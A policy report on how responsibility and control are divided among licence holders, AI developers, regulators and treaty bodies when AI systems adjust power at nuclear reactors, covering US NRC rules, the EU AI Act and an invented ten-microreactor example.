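# Control and accountability when AI systems operate critical facilities under regulation

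## Licence holders, developers, regulators and treaty bodies

A critical facility is an installation whose failure can harm many people at once, such as a nuclear power plant, a power grid, a water works or a chemical plant. A company needs the state's permission to run a nuclear plant and must meet conditions that a public authority enforces. Those conditions were mostly written with human staff in mind. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes over part of the work, who answers for what the system does and how control passes between people and the system both need to be settled again. This section starts with nuclear power because it has the fullest written rules on both.

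### Who does what at an ordinary plant

A reactor runs under a licence, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* defines as a legal document in which a regulatory body authorises someone to create a nuclear installation and perform specified activities. Because the licence covers only specified activities, permission to run a plant in one way does not automatically cover running it in another. A change in who or what operates the controls can therefore raise the question of whether the licence still allows the operation.

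The regulator is the authority, or system of authorities, that a government legally empowers to license and oversee plants. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does not run reactors itself.

The licence holder is the organisation that receives the licence and answers to the regulator for the plant's safety. American rules call it the licensee. The IAEA's *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide to its responsibilities from commissioning through operation to the preparations for decommissioning, calls it the operating organization. Nuclear liability treaties call it the operator, which can be confusing because a licensed operator in a control room is an individual with authority to handle the reactor's controls. At an ordinary plant, licensed operators work on site in shifts. They start up the reactor, change its power, respond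 to alarms and follow written procedures when something goes wrong.

The developer builds, supplies and updates the AI system. It usually holds no licence for the plant, and its engineers may never have been in the control room. But they know how they trained the software and what the next update will change, which the licence holder cannot easily find out alone. Suppliers of conventional pumps or valves also know their products better than the buyer does, but they do not change how installed equipment behaves by sending out a new version.

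A treaty body is an international organisation that administers a treaty or sets standards for a sector. Nuclear power has the IAEA, shipping has the International Maritime Organization, and aviation has the International Civil Aviation Organization. The IAEA writes safety standards and sends review teams to states that ask for them. Hou (2025), in *China's use of digital, AI tools praised by intl body*, describes one such visit, requested by the Chinese government, in which 24 experts spent 12 days comparing China's regulation of nuclear and radiation safety with IAEA standards. The IAEA does not license power plants, so a licence holder that wants permission for an AI system has to get it from the national regulator.

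### Control systems and protection systems

Most reactors have two sets of automatic equipment, and much of what an AI could safely do depends on the difference between them. The control system keeps the plant at its intended output. The NRC's *Item A-47*, a summary of a long-running safety review, describes control systems as the equipment that holds pressure and temperature within prescribed limits during startup, shutdown and normal power operation. The protection system trips the reactor (quickly shuts down the chain reaction) when certain measurements pass their allowable limits. It also starts emergency cooling of the core. The IAEA's safety glossary says that a protection system, on sensing an abnormal condition, "automatically initiates actions" to prevent an unsafe one, so nobody has to approve the trip.

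Machines have long acted alone at nuclear plants, but on narrow tasks with settings that engineers chose in advance. An AI controller would have a wider task, since it might choose among many possible movements of the controls, in combinations that no engineer had listed.

American design rules for nuclear plants keep control systems and protection systems apart. The general design criteria, in the copy that CustomsMobile publishes, include separate entries on the protection system's reliability, independence and failure modes, and another on "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". This suggests that an AI could run the control system but be kept out of the protection system, which would catch the control system's mistakes.

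The arrangement is sensible, but the NRC review is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because an AI that never touches the protection system can still drive a plant towards the conditions that system exists to stop. Control systems do not count as safety equipment in the American scheme, and no accident analysis relies on them. The NRC's staff nevertheless looked for control-system failures, alone or in combination, that could cause overpressure, overheating, overcooling, overfilling or an unwanted change in the chain reaction. They concluded that most plants already had substantial protection against such failures, but recommended that plants have systems to stop the reactor vessel or steam generators from overfilling and the steam generators from boiling dry, that plants test these systems periodically, and that some rewrite their emergency procedures. The NRC issued new requirements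 based on this work in 1989.

Not every reactor separates its protection system from its other subsystems. NRC guidance for research reactors and similar non-power facilities is based on the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without this separation. A trial on a research reactor may therefore provide little evidence of how an AI and a separate protection system would behave together at a power plant.

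### Four roles for AI

"Using AI in a nuclear plant" can mean very different things. Suppose electricity demand is falling and a plant has to cut its output by a tenth this evening.

An AI that answers staff questions can find the procedure for reducing power and the record of the last reduction. A person reads these, decides what to do and does it. An AI that advises on actions proposes the reduction step by step, with a rate and a stopping point. A licensed operator accepts or rejects the proposal before anything at the plant changes.

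In supervised operation, the AI lowers the power by itself while a person watches and can intervene. It may act only within a range of plant conditions called the operating envelope. In unattended operation, it does the same work with nobody watching continuously, and people come when the system or an alarm alerts them.

The formal break is between advice and supervised operation, where the AI stops needing approval for each step. In practice this break can blur, because a licensed operator who has accepted four hundred good recommendations in a row may accept the next one without reading it. The AI is then close to controlling the plant, even though a human still formally approves each step. The line between supervised and unattended operation is even harder to see from outside, because the same program on the same reactor becomes unattended when the person at the screen turns to something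 else.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

American nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which reports that nearly every one of the 94 US reactors received an offer this year to integrate AI "into its operations", and that most accepted. But the two main products are document assistants, which the article says "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

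The better documented of the two is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon released to the whole US fleet in August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it began with two tools. One answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events at plants, by meaning as well as by keyword. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search model on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The launch followed a six-month pilot, and Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users.

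*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists Atomic Canyon as NIVA's developer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (an industry body) as sponsor and the Electric Power Research Institute as project manager. Eight organisations sit on the oversight committee, all power companies or industry bodies. The NRC is not a member, which seems reasonable for a search tool but would be strange for a system that moved control rods.

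A third NIVA tool will influence plant operation more directly. Austin describes it as a source of "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions", which means it will advise on actions, even if a person still carries out every step. In March, this troubleshooting module was scheduled for the second quarter of 2026, but by August World Nuclear News was reporting a pilot later in the year.

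Other advisory tools are already in use. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions an IAEA award for ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. Blue Wave AI Labs developed it with two licence holders, Constellation and Southern Nuclear. Its forecasts can influence how people plan to run the reactor, so errors matter, but the software does not carry out the plan.

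Automatic control is at an earlier stage. According to Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, engineers at Purdue University have changed a research reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States. Larson (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, that Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are working on AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. Both projects are still some way from automatic control of a commercial plant that sells electricity under a power-reactor licence.

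The most ambitious plan is a Chinese road map called "AI for ADANES", which scientists presented in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is a reactor system with a subcritical core, in which the chain reaction dies away unless a particle accelerator keeps supplying neutrons. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes an AI architecture for the system's whole life, from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance. The architecture's five layers cover, in order, shared data, physics-based models, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents and "continuous evolution".

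第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026), a Chinese business-news item, lists four planned uses of AI, which are fast simulation to shorten design work, control that keeps the accelerator's beam steady over long periods, early warning of faults, and digital support for safety assessment. Only beam control would put AI at the controls, and the beam is important because it sustains the reaction. None of these uses is running at a power plant yet. The facility that will test the engineering is still under construction. 孙 and 郑 (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, describe the intended stages as tests of principle, engineering tests, demonstration and then industrial use.

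None of these accounts describes a power reactor at which AI already moves the controls without a person approving each step. This does not prove that no such reactor exists, because the American reporting concentrates on language-model assistants and the Chinese announcement concerns a future system. The accounts are consistent with a forecast by Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) that regulation and risk will keep people involved in running plants for a very long time. Lauderdale sells assistants to cautious customers and has an incentive to reassure them, so the forecast deserves less weight than the lack of any such reactor in these accounts.

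The finding does not apply to grids or water works, which have their own hazards and rules. A July report from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cites one speaker's warning of severe consequences if attackers feed false data to AI systems on grids. Guo Jianbo, a member of the academy, proposed building a digital twin, a computer replica of the power system, to verify AI-generated strategies. The proposal does not establish how many AI decisions already take effect without a person's approval.

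Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US NRC's *Super Intelligence* page now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what the agency used to call AI. The new term covers the same technologies, including document assistants, and does not imply any particular level of capability.

### An invented example: ten reactors and two operators

Since no power reactor offers a documented case to follow, an invented one has to do. Every detail of it is made up.

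A licence holder in Country A runs ten identical microreactors, which are small enough to be built in a factory and delivered by lorry or ship. No staff work at the reactors. Two licensed operators on shift at a remote centre, also in Country A, look after all ten. A separate developer in Country B supplied the AI system and will continue to supply updates. The AI now only advises, but the licence holder wants it to adjust each reactor's power, first under supervision and later unattended. Country A's regulator must decide whether to allow this. Country B's nuclear regulator has not licensed the reactors and has no say over how they run. Both countries belong to the IAEA.

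Each reactor has a protection system separate from the control system that the AI would use. In an accident, the reactor shuts down by itself and stays safe without anyone having to start a pump or open a valve to remove the heat left in the core. A real applicant would have to prove this, but this report assumes it. The assumption is generous because it means that nobody has to reach a remote site within minutes to save the core.

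Each licensed operator oversees five reactors, so it is doubtful that anyone is watching a given unit at a given moment, and calling the reactors "supervised" may be inaccurate from the first day. The ten reactors are identical and run the same software, so they share its defects, and one bad update from Country B could disturb all of them in the same hour. The protection systems might then shut down all ten safely, but the towns that depend on them would still lose power.

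## Settling each party's duties before the AI takes over

If a faulty update from Country B disturbs all ten reactors in the same hour, Country A's regulator will call the licence holder. The developer wrote the update, but the licence holder applied to run the reactors and agreed to keep them safe. States in the Convention on Nuclear Safety must place the prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, and a purchase contract cannot transfer that responsibility. The contract can require the developer to do certain work and to pay if the work is bad, but the regulator is not a party to it.

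### What the licence holder keeps

Several American rules apply this idea. Under Appendix B to Part 50 of the nuclear regulations, a company applying for a reactor licence may hire contractors to run its quality assurance programme but stays responsible for it.

An October 2026 rule lets applicants for commercial NRC licences rely on evidence from demonstration reactors of the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The agency's release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), states that applicants "remain responsible" for meeting every legal requirement. The rule requires them to show how the earlier authorisation satisfies the NRC's own regulations and to account for any change in design, site or hazards. Since even a federal department's approval does not relieve an applicant of this work, a software company's certificate is unlikely to do so.

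The licence holder needs people who can understand the developer's test results, refuse an update and run the reactors without the AI. A company that has lost these people is still responsible for the reactors but can do little to fulfil that responsibility.

### What the regulator takes on

Country A's regulator decides whether the AI may control the reactors, and it can send inspectors and order the licence holder to stop using the system. The regulator is accountable for doing these jobs competently, but is not responsible for running the plant. Its inspectors see only a sample of the work. If approval transferred responsibility, the licence holder would have less reason to look for faults just when the AI was new to the plant.

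AI may involve regulators more closely in daily operation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing reports after the event will not be enough, and that human reviewers will need live access to logs and test results, possibly with authority to suspend a system. The paper covers online platforms, data protection, financial services and the EU AI Act, but not reactors.

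With live access to the ten reactors, an inspector might see the AI drifting towards a limit. If the regulator did nothing, the licence holder might later argue that the regulator had agreed. Before it connects any screen, Country A should write into the licence that the regulator's silence is not approval.

### American duties on suppliers

Suppliers to American plants also have duties, mainly under Part 21 of the nuclear regulations, which eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* reproduces as it stood in June 2026. For a delivered part, a "deviation" is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. Once a supplier has documented a deviation, it has 60 days to determine whether it could create a substantial safety hazard, or to send the NRC an interim report. A supplier that cannot judge this must tell its customers within five working days so that they can.

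If the evaluation finds a defect, a director or responsible officer must be told within five working days. That person must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. They may delegate sending the notice but remain responsible for it. The written report must give the number and location of all affected components. This is useful because a supplier may know of other plants with the same fault when its customers do not.

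Suppliers must evaluate deviations as soon as practicable, but the maximum time limits allow nearly ten weeks between documenting a fault and first telling the regulator of a defect. That delay may be tolerable for a valve with a slow leak, but a faulty AI model could be running all ten reactors in the meantime.

A larger problem is that Part 21 may not apply to the AI's developer at all. It covers suppliers of "basic components", which in a power plant are roughly the parts needed to keep the reactor's coolant contained, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit an accident that could expose people off site to radiation. An AI that only adjusts power through the control system would probably not be a basic component, because the control system is not normally safety equipment. Its developer would then have no duty under Part 21 to report a fault. Even a fault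 that made all ten protection systems shut down their reactors and blacked out the towns would probably not be a substantial safety hazard, since the reactors would have kept their safety functions.

Even when an AI system counts as a basic component, its developer's duty to report deviations depends on the contract saying specifically what the AI must do. A pump that delivers less than its specified flow clearly deviates, but almost nothing an AI does will clearly depart from a contract that asks for "safe and efficient control". The licence holder therefore has to write down what the AI must do when, for example, a sensor fails or demand drops suddenly.

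Quality assurance rules require a basic component either to come from a quality programme that complies with Appendix B or to go through "dedication". In dedication, the buyer or another organisation identifies the characteristics that an ordinary commercial product's safety function depends on and verifies them by inspection, test or analysis. Whoever dedicates the product must report defects in it, and the original supplier is exempt. A licence holder that dedicated a general-purpose AI model would then be responsible for reporting defects in a product whose training it had never seen.

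The model might not be eligible for dedication under Part 21, which excludes products whose important characteristics nobody can verify without inspections during design and manufacture. A trained model seems likely to fall under this exclusion, because tests on the finished model show mainly how it behaves in those tests. The developer would then have to build it under a nuclear quality programme from the start, which few AI companies are likely to have.

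Some of this may change. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which contains the proposed Part 57 rules, would also amend Part 21. A separate NRC proposal from July would let licensees use a new, internationally aligned quality assurance standard. Neither proposal would remove the need to decide whether an AI controller is safety equipment.

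### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The EU AI Act provides another way to regulate the developer. It covers AI in every sector and applies to foreign companies that supply users in the EU. The "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. If Country A were in the EU, the developer would be the provider and the licence holder would be the deployer.

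The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that these include AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider must document the system, make it robust, design it so that people can oversee it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid full automation, but it requires human oversight measures, which can include operating limits that the AI cannot override.

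Reed and colleagues describe the deployer's duties to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, check the quality of input data, keep logs and monitor the system. They read most of these as duties to take care. The deployer must also suspend the system when it has reason to think the system may be creating a risk, and they read this duty as absolute. A licence holder that suspends a reactor controller needs someone ready to take over, whereas a bank can suspend a credit-scoring system and let applicants wait.

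It is uncertain whether an AI that adjusts a reactor's power is a safety component. Sharma and Pursiainen describe safety components as parts whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. A bad controller could do that, but the licence holder might reply that the separate protection system is there to prevent it. The EU amended the Act this year through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). One of its recitals calls the notion of a safety component "crucial" to the high-risk classification and states that it should be "targeted", which suggests a narrower class. The same controller could therefore fall outside the main supplier duties on both sides of the Atlantic, in each case because it is not "safety" equipment.

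According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it, or turns it to a high-risk use. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A licence holder that chose settings within a range the developer had assessed would probably remain a deployer. If it retrained the model on its own reactors' data, or took a system sold for giving advice and connected it to the controls, it could take on a developer's duties without knowing the system as well as the developer does.

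None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The regulation that postponed them is dated 8 July 2026 and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the listed high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure. The duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules follow on 2 August 2028. Most of the technical standards are also missing. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. A licence holder signing a contract now should write the duties into it rather than wait for the Act to impose them.

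### The responsibility gap

The American and European rules both work best when someone can foresee what the equipment will do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued, in *The Responsibility Gap*, that with machines that learn this may be impossible. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the argument as the starting point for their own work on liability. Laid out in steps, it is as follows:

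1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means that they can predict its behaviour and change it.
2. The maker and the user of an ordinary machine have this control between them. The maker fixes how it behaves and the user works it according to the instructions.
3. A learning machine goes on changing as it gains experience. The maker or user "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", in Matthias's words.
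4. So neither the maker nor the user has the control that responsibility requires.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility either, which leaves nobody.

The usual legal reply is that the opening step is wrong, because the law often makes people answer for things they do not control. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Roman masters were liable for business their slaves conducted, that employers are liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, and that someone hurt by an animal sues its owner. Like an animal, an AI system is legally property and has no duties of its own.

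These examples show that someone can be answerable without being in control, but the liability was often limited. A Roman master who had not ordered a transaction was liable only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage. Reed and colleagues add that responsibility for agents and machines today depends on which risks a person could foresee and what precautions they took. Matthias thinks this foresight is missing, so the legal reply to him works only where the duty does not depend on foresight.

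Reed and colleagues looked for such duties by asking on what basis existing regimes hold users responsible for an AI's unexpected acts. They distinguish duties to achieve an outcome from duties to take care. Data protection law mostly imposes duties to achieve outcomes, and the authorities have shown little patience with the excuse that the AI did it. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. It could not predict each score, but it had chosen to use the system. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the results.

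Outcome duties are less strict in practice than they appear. Reed and colleagues note that regulators often ask a firm that followed official guidance only to correct the fault for the future, and that regulators find it hard to punish isolated failures severely when the firm had a reasonable system for managing risk. They see the result as a standard of "due diligence", stricter than ordinary reasonable care but short of an absolute duty. Country A's regulator could therefore weaken the licence holder's responsibility by publishing a checklist for AI control that the licence holder then completes.

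The argument also relies on a stricter standard of control than a reactor needs. The licence holder need not predict everything the AI does as long as it can keep the AI inside the operating envelope. It can also forbid the AI to learn while in service, so that the model changes only when the licence holder accepts an update. A fixed model may still behave strangely in conditions absent from its training, which is a reason to enforce the envelope with something other than the AI. Reed and colleagues reach a similar view for data protection, where regulators have treated deploying an AI without technical restrictions as a breach in itself. The licence holder should therefore answer to the regulator whenever the AI leaves the envelope, however surprising the cause.

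So the gap does not leave the reactors without a responsible party. But the licence holder may be responsible for a fault that only the developer could have found, and making the duty stricter does not give it the missing knowledge. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers keep information confidential, that they may not know of a risk they have created, and that some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. Careful monitoring also produces evidence that a regulator can use against the firm that did the monitoring, so a firm may prefer not to know. (Whether a particular person deserves blame, and who pays the victims, are separate questions.)

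### Three ways to divide responsibility

The simplest arrangement is for the licence holder to answer for everything. The regulator then deals with one organisation, the one that can take the AI off the controls. The licence holder also has a strong reason to choose its developer carefully. However, it lacks information and has to get this from the developer by contract.

Regulators can help buyers get commitments from suppliers. In Britain, regulated financial firms that outsource work must ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues say these rules encouraged suppliers to offer terms written for financial firms, but they expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises because the main risk is so hard to predict. The owner of ten small reactors would also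 have little bargaining power against a large AI company.

The regulator could also license the developer. It could then demand test results from the company that holds them, and punish that company for hiding a fault. British financial law has something close to this. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with set scenarios, take part in incident exercises and undergo an annual review.

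Nuclear law has its own precedent, since companies that design or manufacture reactors can need NRC approval even if they never run one. eCFR's *Reporting of defects and noncompliance*, a section of the newer Part 53 rules, attaches defect-reporting duties to manufacturing licences. A licence can also make enforcement easier. Under Part 21, a supplier's director faces a civil penalty for "knowingly and consciously" failing to notify, whereas an NRC licensee can face one simply for failing to notify. The licensee therefore has much less incentive than the director to avoid finding out about defects.

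When two companies are licensed, each can blame the other. A foreign developer may also face different rules in every country where it has customers, and its own government may object. Part 21 covers only suppliers doing business in the United States. Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise to understand what AI suppliers would tell them.

The developer could instead become the licence holder. This addresses the responsibility gap most directly, because the company that knows the AI would also control the plant. American rules may soon make a similar arrangement easier for reactor manufacturers. According to congress.wiki, the proposed Part 57 would let manufacturers consolidate a microreactor applicant's activities in a single licence. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that one joint application could cover any number of operating licences for reactors of essentially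 the same design. However, Part 57 was still a proposal in October 2026, and a company that builds reactors is much better placed to run them than one that builds AI.

To hold the licence itself, an AI developer would have to acquire a nuclear operating organisation, with the staff and money to keep the reactors safe for decades. It would also lose a sceptical customer, because the person at the licence holder who can examine an update and refuse it would then work for the people who wrote it.

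Country A should probably leave full responsibility for the safety of the ten reactors with the licence holder and give the developer a few direct duties under a limited licence. The developer would have to report defects to Country A's regulator, keep records, open them to inspection and give notice of changes. These duties should cover any AI that moves the controls, whether or not the law classes it as safety equipment. Because the developer is abroad, it should have to keep a legal representative in Country A, and the purchase contract should repeat the same duties in case the licence proves hard to enforce across the border.

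### Duties at the ten reactors

The table below assumes that Country A adopts this arrangement. The licence holder answers to the regulator for safety in every row, so the entries show who must do the work. Where an entry names two parties, their tasks differ, because two companies that share one task may each wait for the other.

The licence holder is mainly responsible for a wrong limit, even if the developer suggested the number, because the licence holder knows what the regulator approved for the reactors. An update can be late because the developer has not finished it or because the licence holder has not installed it, so each party needs its own deadline. In both cases, the licence holder must restrict or switch off the AI if the known fault makes waiting unsafe. If the developer receives operating data from the reactors, it is a useful second source on events the licence holder fails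 to report. It should tell the regulator directly what it sees, even though it may be reluctant to embarrass a customer.

| What goes wrong | Who must prevent it | Who must detect it | Who must report it | Who must correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design defect:** the AI raises power when two sensors disagree | Developer designs and tests against it; licence holder runs its own acceptance tests | Developer watches for it at all its customers; licence holder checks plant records | Developer tells the licence holder and regulator; licence holder reports any defect it finds to both | Licence holder takes the AI off the controls; developer repairs it; licence holder tests the repair before use |
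| **Wrong limit:** the operating envelope allows more power than the regulator approved | Licence holder sets the limit and has a second person check it; developer discloses the AI's known weaknesses | Licence holder compares installed limits with approved ones; regulator checks a sample | Licence holder tells the regulator | Licence holder corrects the limit at all ten reactors |
| **Missed alarm:** a reactor calls for help and neither licensed operator responds | Licence holder provides enough staff and a backup call; developer makes the AI's alarms clear | The other licensed operator, or a duty manager whom the backup call reaches | Licensed operators tell the licence holder; licence holder tells the regulator | Licensed operator deals with the reactor; licence holder fixes staffing or procedures; developer fixes any software cause |
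| **Late update:** a known fault stays in service after the repair is due | Developer delivers by its deadline; licence holder tests and installs by its own | Licence holder keeps a dated list of open faults | Developer warns the licence holder of delay; licence holder tells the regulator which reactors have the fault | Licence holder restricts or switches off the AI; developer completes the repair |
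| **Unreported event:** the AI leaves its envelope and nobody tells the regulator | Licence holder sets clear reporting rules and protects staff who use them | Regulator inspects logs; developer reviews the operating data it receives | Licence holder reports as soon as it learns of the event; developer reports directly what it sees | Licence holder repairs its reporting process; regulator checks the repair and penalises concealment |

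## Checking whether the law lets an AI hold the controls

The duties set out for the ten reactors assume that the law lets an AI change a reactor's power. American law does not directly settle whether it can, because the NRC wrote its operating rules around people. The rules cover who may handle the controls and how many of those people must be on shift. An applicant has to work out from them what an AI is allowed to do.

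Applicants can choose between two sets of rules, and may soon have a third. The first set, Parts 50 and 52 of the nuclear regulations, covers the plants now running. Part 50 is the oldest, and Part 52 has the same staffing conditions. The second set, Part 53, is open to new reactors of any size. The third, Part 57, is still a proposal and would cover microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks.

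### Part 50 and its fixed crews

Section 50.54 lists conditions that apply to every power reactor licensed under the older rules. Paragraph (i) forbids the licence holder to let anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, with a few exceptions such as supervised trainees. Senior operators may also direct the other operators. "Controls" here means only equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. Part 55 governs how an individual gets a licence, which involves an application to the NRC, an examination and a doctor's certificate.

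Paragraph (k) requires a licensed person at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and paragraph (m) sets the minimum crew. A site with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Ten such sites would need 40 people on duty at any moment, while the remote centre in the example has two. With five crews taking turns, the ten sites would need about 200 people on the payroll.

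Control rooms already use automatic equipment under these rules. At many plants, the control system automatically moves the control rods to hold a temperature steady, and the NRC treats that system as equipment working under the licensed operator at the controls. It might treat an AI that only held the output steady the same way.

However, section 50.54 does not permit load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals, according to the NRC's explanation of Part 57 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A grid company can ask a plant to reduce power, but a licensed operator has to make the reduction. The older rules therefore require a person to make the evening power reduction that the AI is supposed to handle.

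A licence holder can ask the NRC to approve something different. In 2021 the agency accepted a plan by the reactor designer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. That is up to four reactors per person, close to the five in the example, but NuScale's operators would work at the plant with conventional automation. Case-by-case permission is also slow. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who calls exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable" and wants applicants to have several optional routes instead.

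The older rules may also be relaxed. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that an NRC proposal from September aims, among other things, to make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible at both existing and new plants. This could change how people qualify for those jobs without changing what software is allowed to do.

### Part 53 and staffing by analysis

The NRC published Part 53 on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. If people must act to limit the consequences of an accident, the rule requires the plant to have individually licensed operators much like those at existing plants. If the design limits the consequences with no human action, the plant's licence holder may use "generally licensed" reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone in a class of people who meets its conditions, without individual applications.

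Part 53 also replaces the fixed crew size with an analysis. The licence holder studies the tasks that people at the plant must do, proposes a crew that can do them, and justifies its size to the NRC. A crew of two for ten reactors could be approved, but the analysis would have to cover average hours and also the worst hour, which in the example is when a faulty update disturbs all ten reactors at once.

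Neither change adds software to the list of those who may handle the controls. Part 53 lets a plant run with fewer people, whom the NRC has vetted less closely, which helps an applicant who wants the AI to do most of the work. The applicant still has to explain why an AI that moves control rods counts as equipment rather than an unlicensed operator.

### Is Part 57 law yet?

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue a final Part 57. In March 2026, officials said the rules under the order were on target for that date, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the planned date for the final rule had slipped to 26 January 2027, as listed in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the advocacy group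 compiles from the NRC's planning pages.

The NRC has very probably missed its deadline, and later evidence supports this. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described October's rule on evidence from government demonstration reactors as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so Part 57 was not final on 28 October. In early December, *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis' nuclear blog, covered final NRC rules from October and November but none on microreactors. The blog could have missed one, but it would be odd to miss the year's biggest microreactor rule.

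The January date is approximate. On the same timeline, the rule on demonstration reactors, due on 4 November, came out on 26 October, and one on contested hearings, due on 20 October, came out in November. Until the NRC publishes a final text, an applicant can only plan around the 1 May version.

### Part 57 clause by clause

The proposal covers reactors that are simple and unlikely to harm people. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's summary, lists six design attributes used to help decide whether a reactor is eligible, including control of the chain reaction, heat removal and retention of radioactive material.

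Proposed section 57.25(a) sets an accident dose criterion of 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly what an average American receives from natural sources in three years. The proposal calls a plant an "operator-dependent facility" if its design requires operator actions to meet that criterion, and an "operator-independent facility" if its design requires none.

This test checks whether the plant needs help, but not directly whether a person or program at the controls could make things worse. A separate clause, on control room design, covers whether "a credible operator or maintenance error" could push the dose over the criterion, but a badly trained AI is neither an operator nor a maintenance worker. An applicant should therefore run the accident analysis with the AI making the most harmful movements that the equipment physically allows. If the dose still stays under 1 rem without anyone intervening,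 the plant is operator-independent in the sense needed for AI control.

**Who may handle the controls.** Only licensed people may operate the controls, again with exceptions for training. At an operator-dependent plant these are individually licensed operators and senior operators, and at an operator-independent plant they are generally licensed ones. Other staff, called auxiliary operators, may run the rest of the equipment without a licence. The two kinds of licence differ a good deal:

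| | General licence | Individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of plant | Operator-independent | Operator-dependent |
| How a person gets it | By meeting the conditions; the licence holder sends the NRC a list of names each year | By applying to the NRC, which decides |
| Training programme | Licence holder designs it; NRC inspects it but does not approve it | NRC approves it |
| First examination | Licence holder runs it under a programme that the NRC has approved | Licence holder may run it under an approved programme, but the NRC may run it instead |
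| Medical examination | None required | Required |

The NRC can still bar an individual from working under the general licence, but it would know least about the people backing up an AI at an operator-independent plant. These people might also have little practice. The NRC accepts that "very long periods may elapse" between occasions when anyone needs to move the controls by hand, and it would let the general licence continue as long as a person's job might one day require them to do so. The plant's licence holder would have to run a programme to keep these people proficient, but would not have to provide a full simulator.

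A neighbouring clause could also rule out unattended operation. It requires a licensed person to monitor the plant whenever equipment other than the controls is manipulated in a way that could affect reactivity or power. On some designs, changing the coolant flow or turbine load would have that effect. If an AI's adjustments count as manipulation, unattended operation would be unlawful even at a plant that needs no help in an accident. The NRC probably had auxiliary operators in mind, but an applicant should get a written answer on whether the clause covers an AI.

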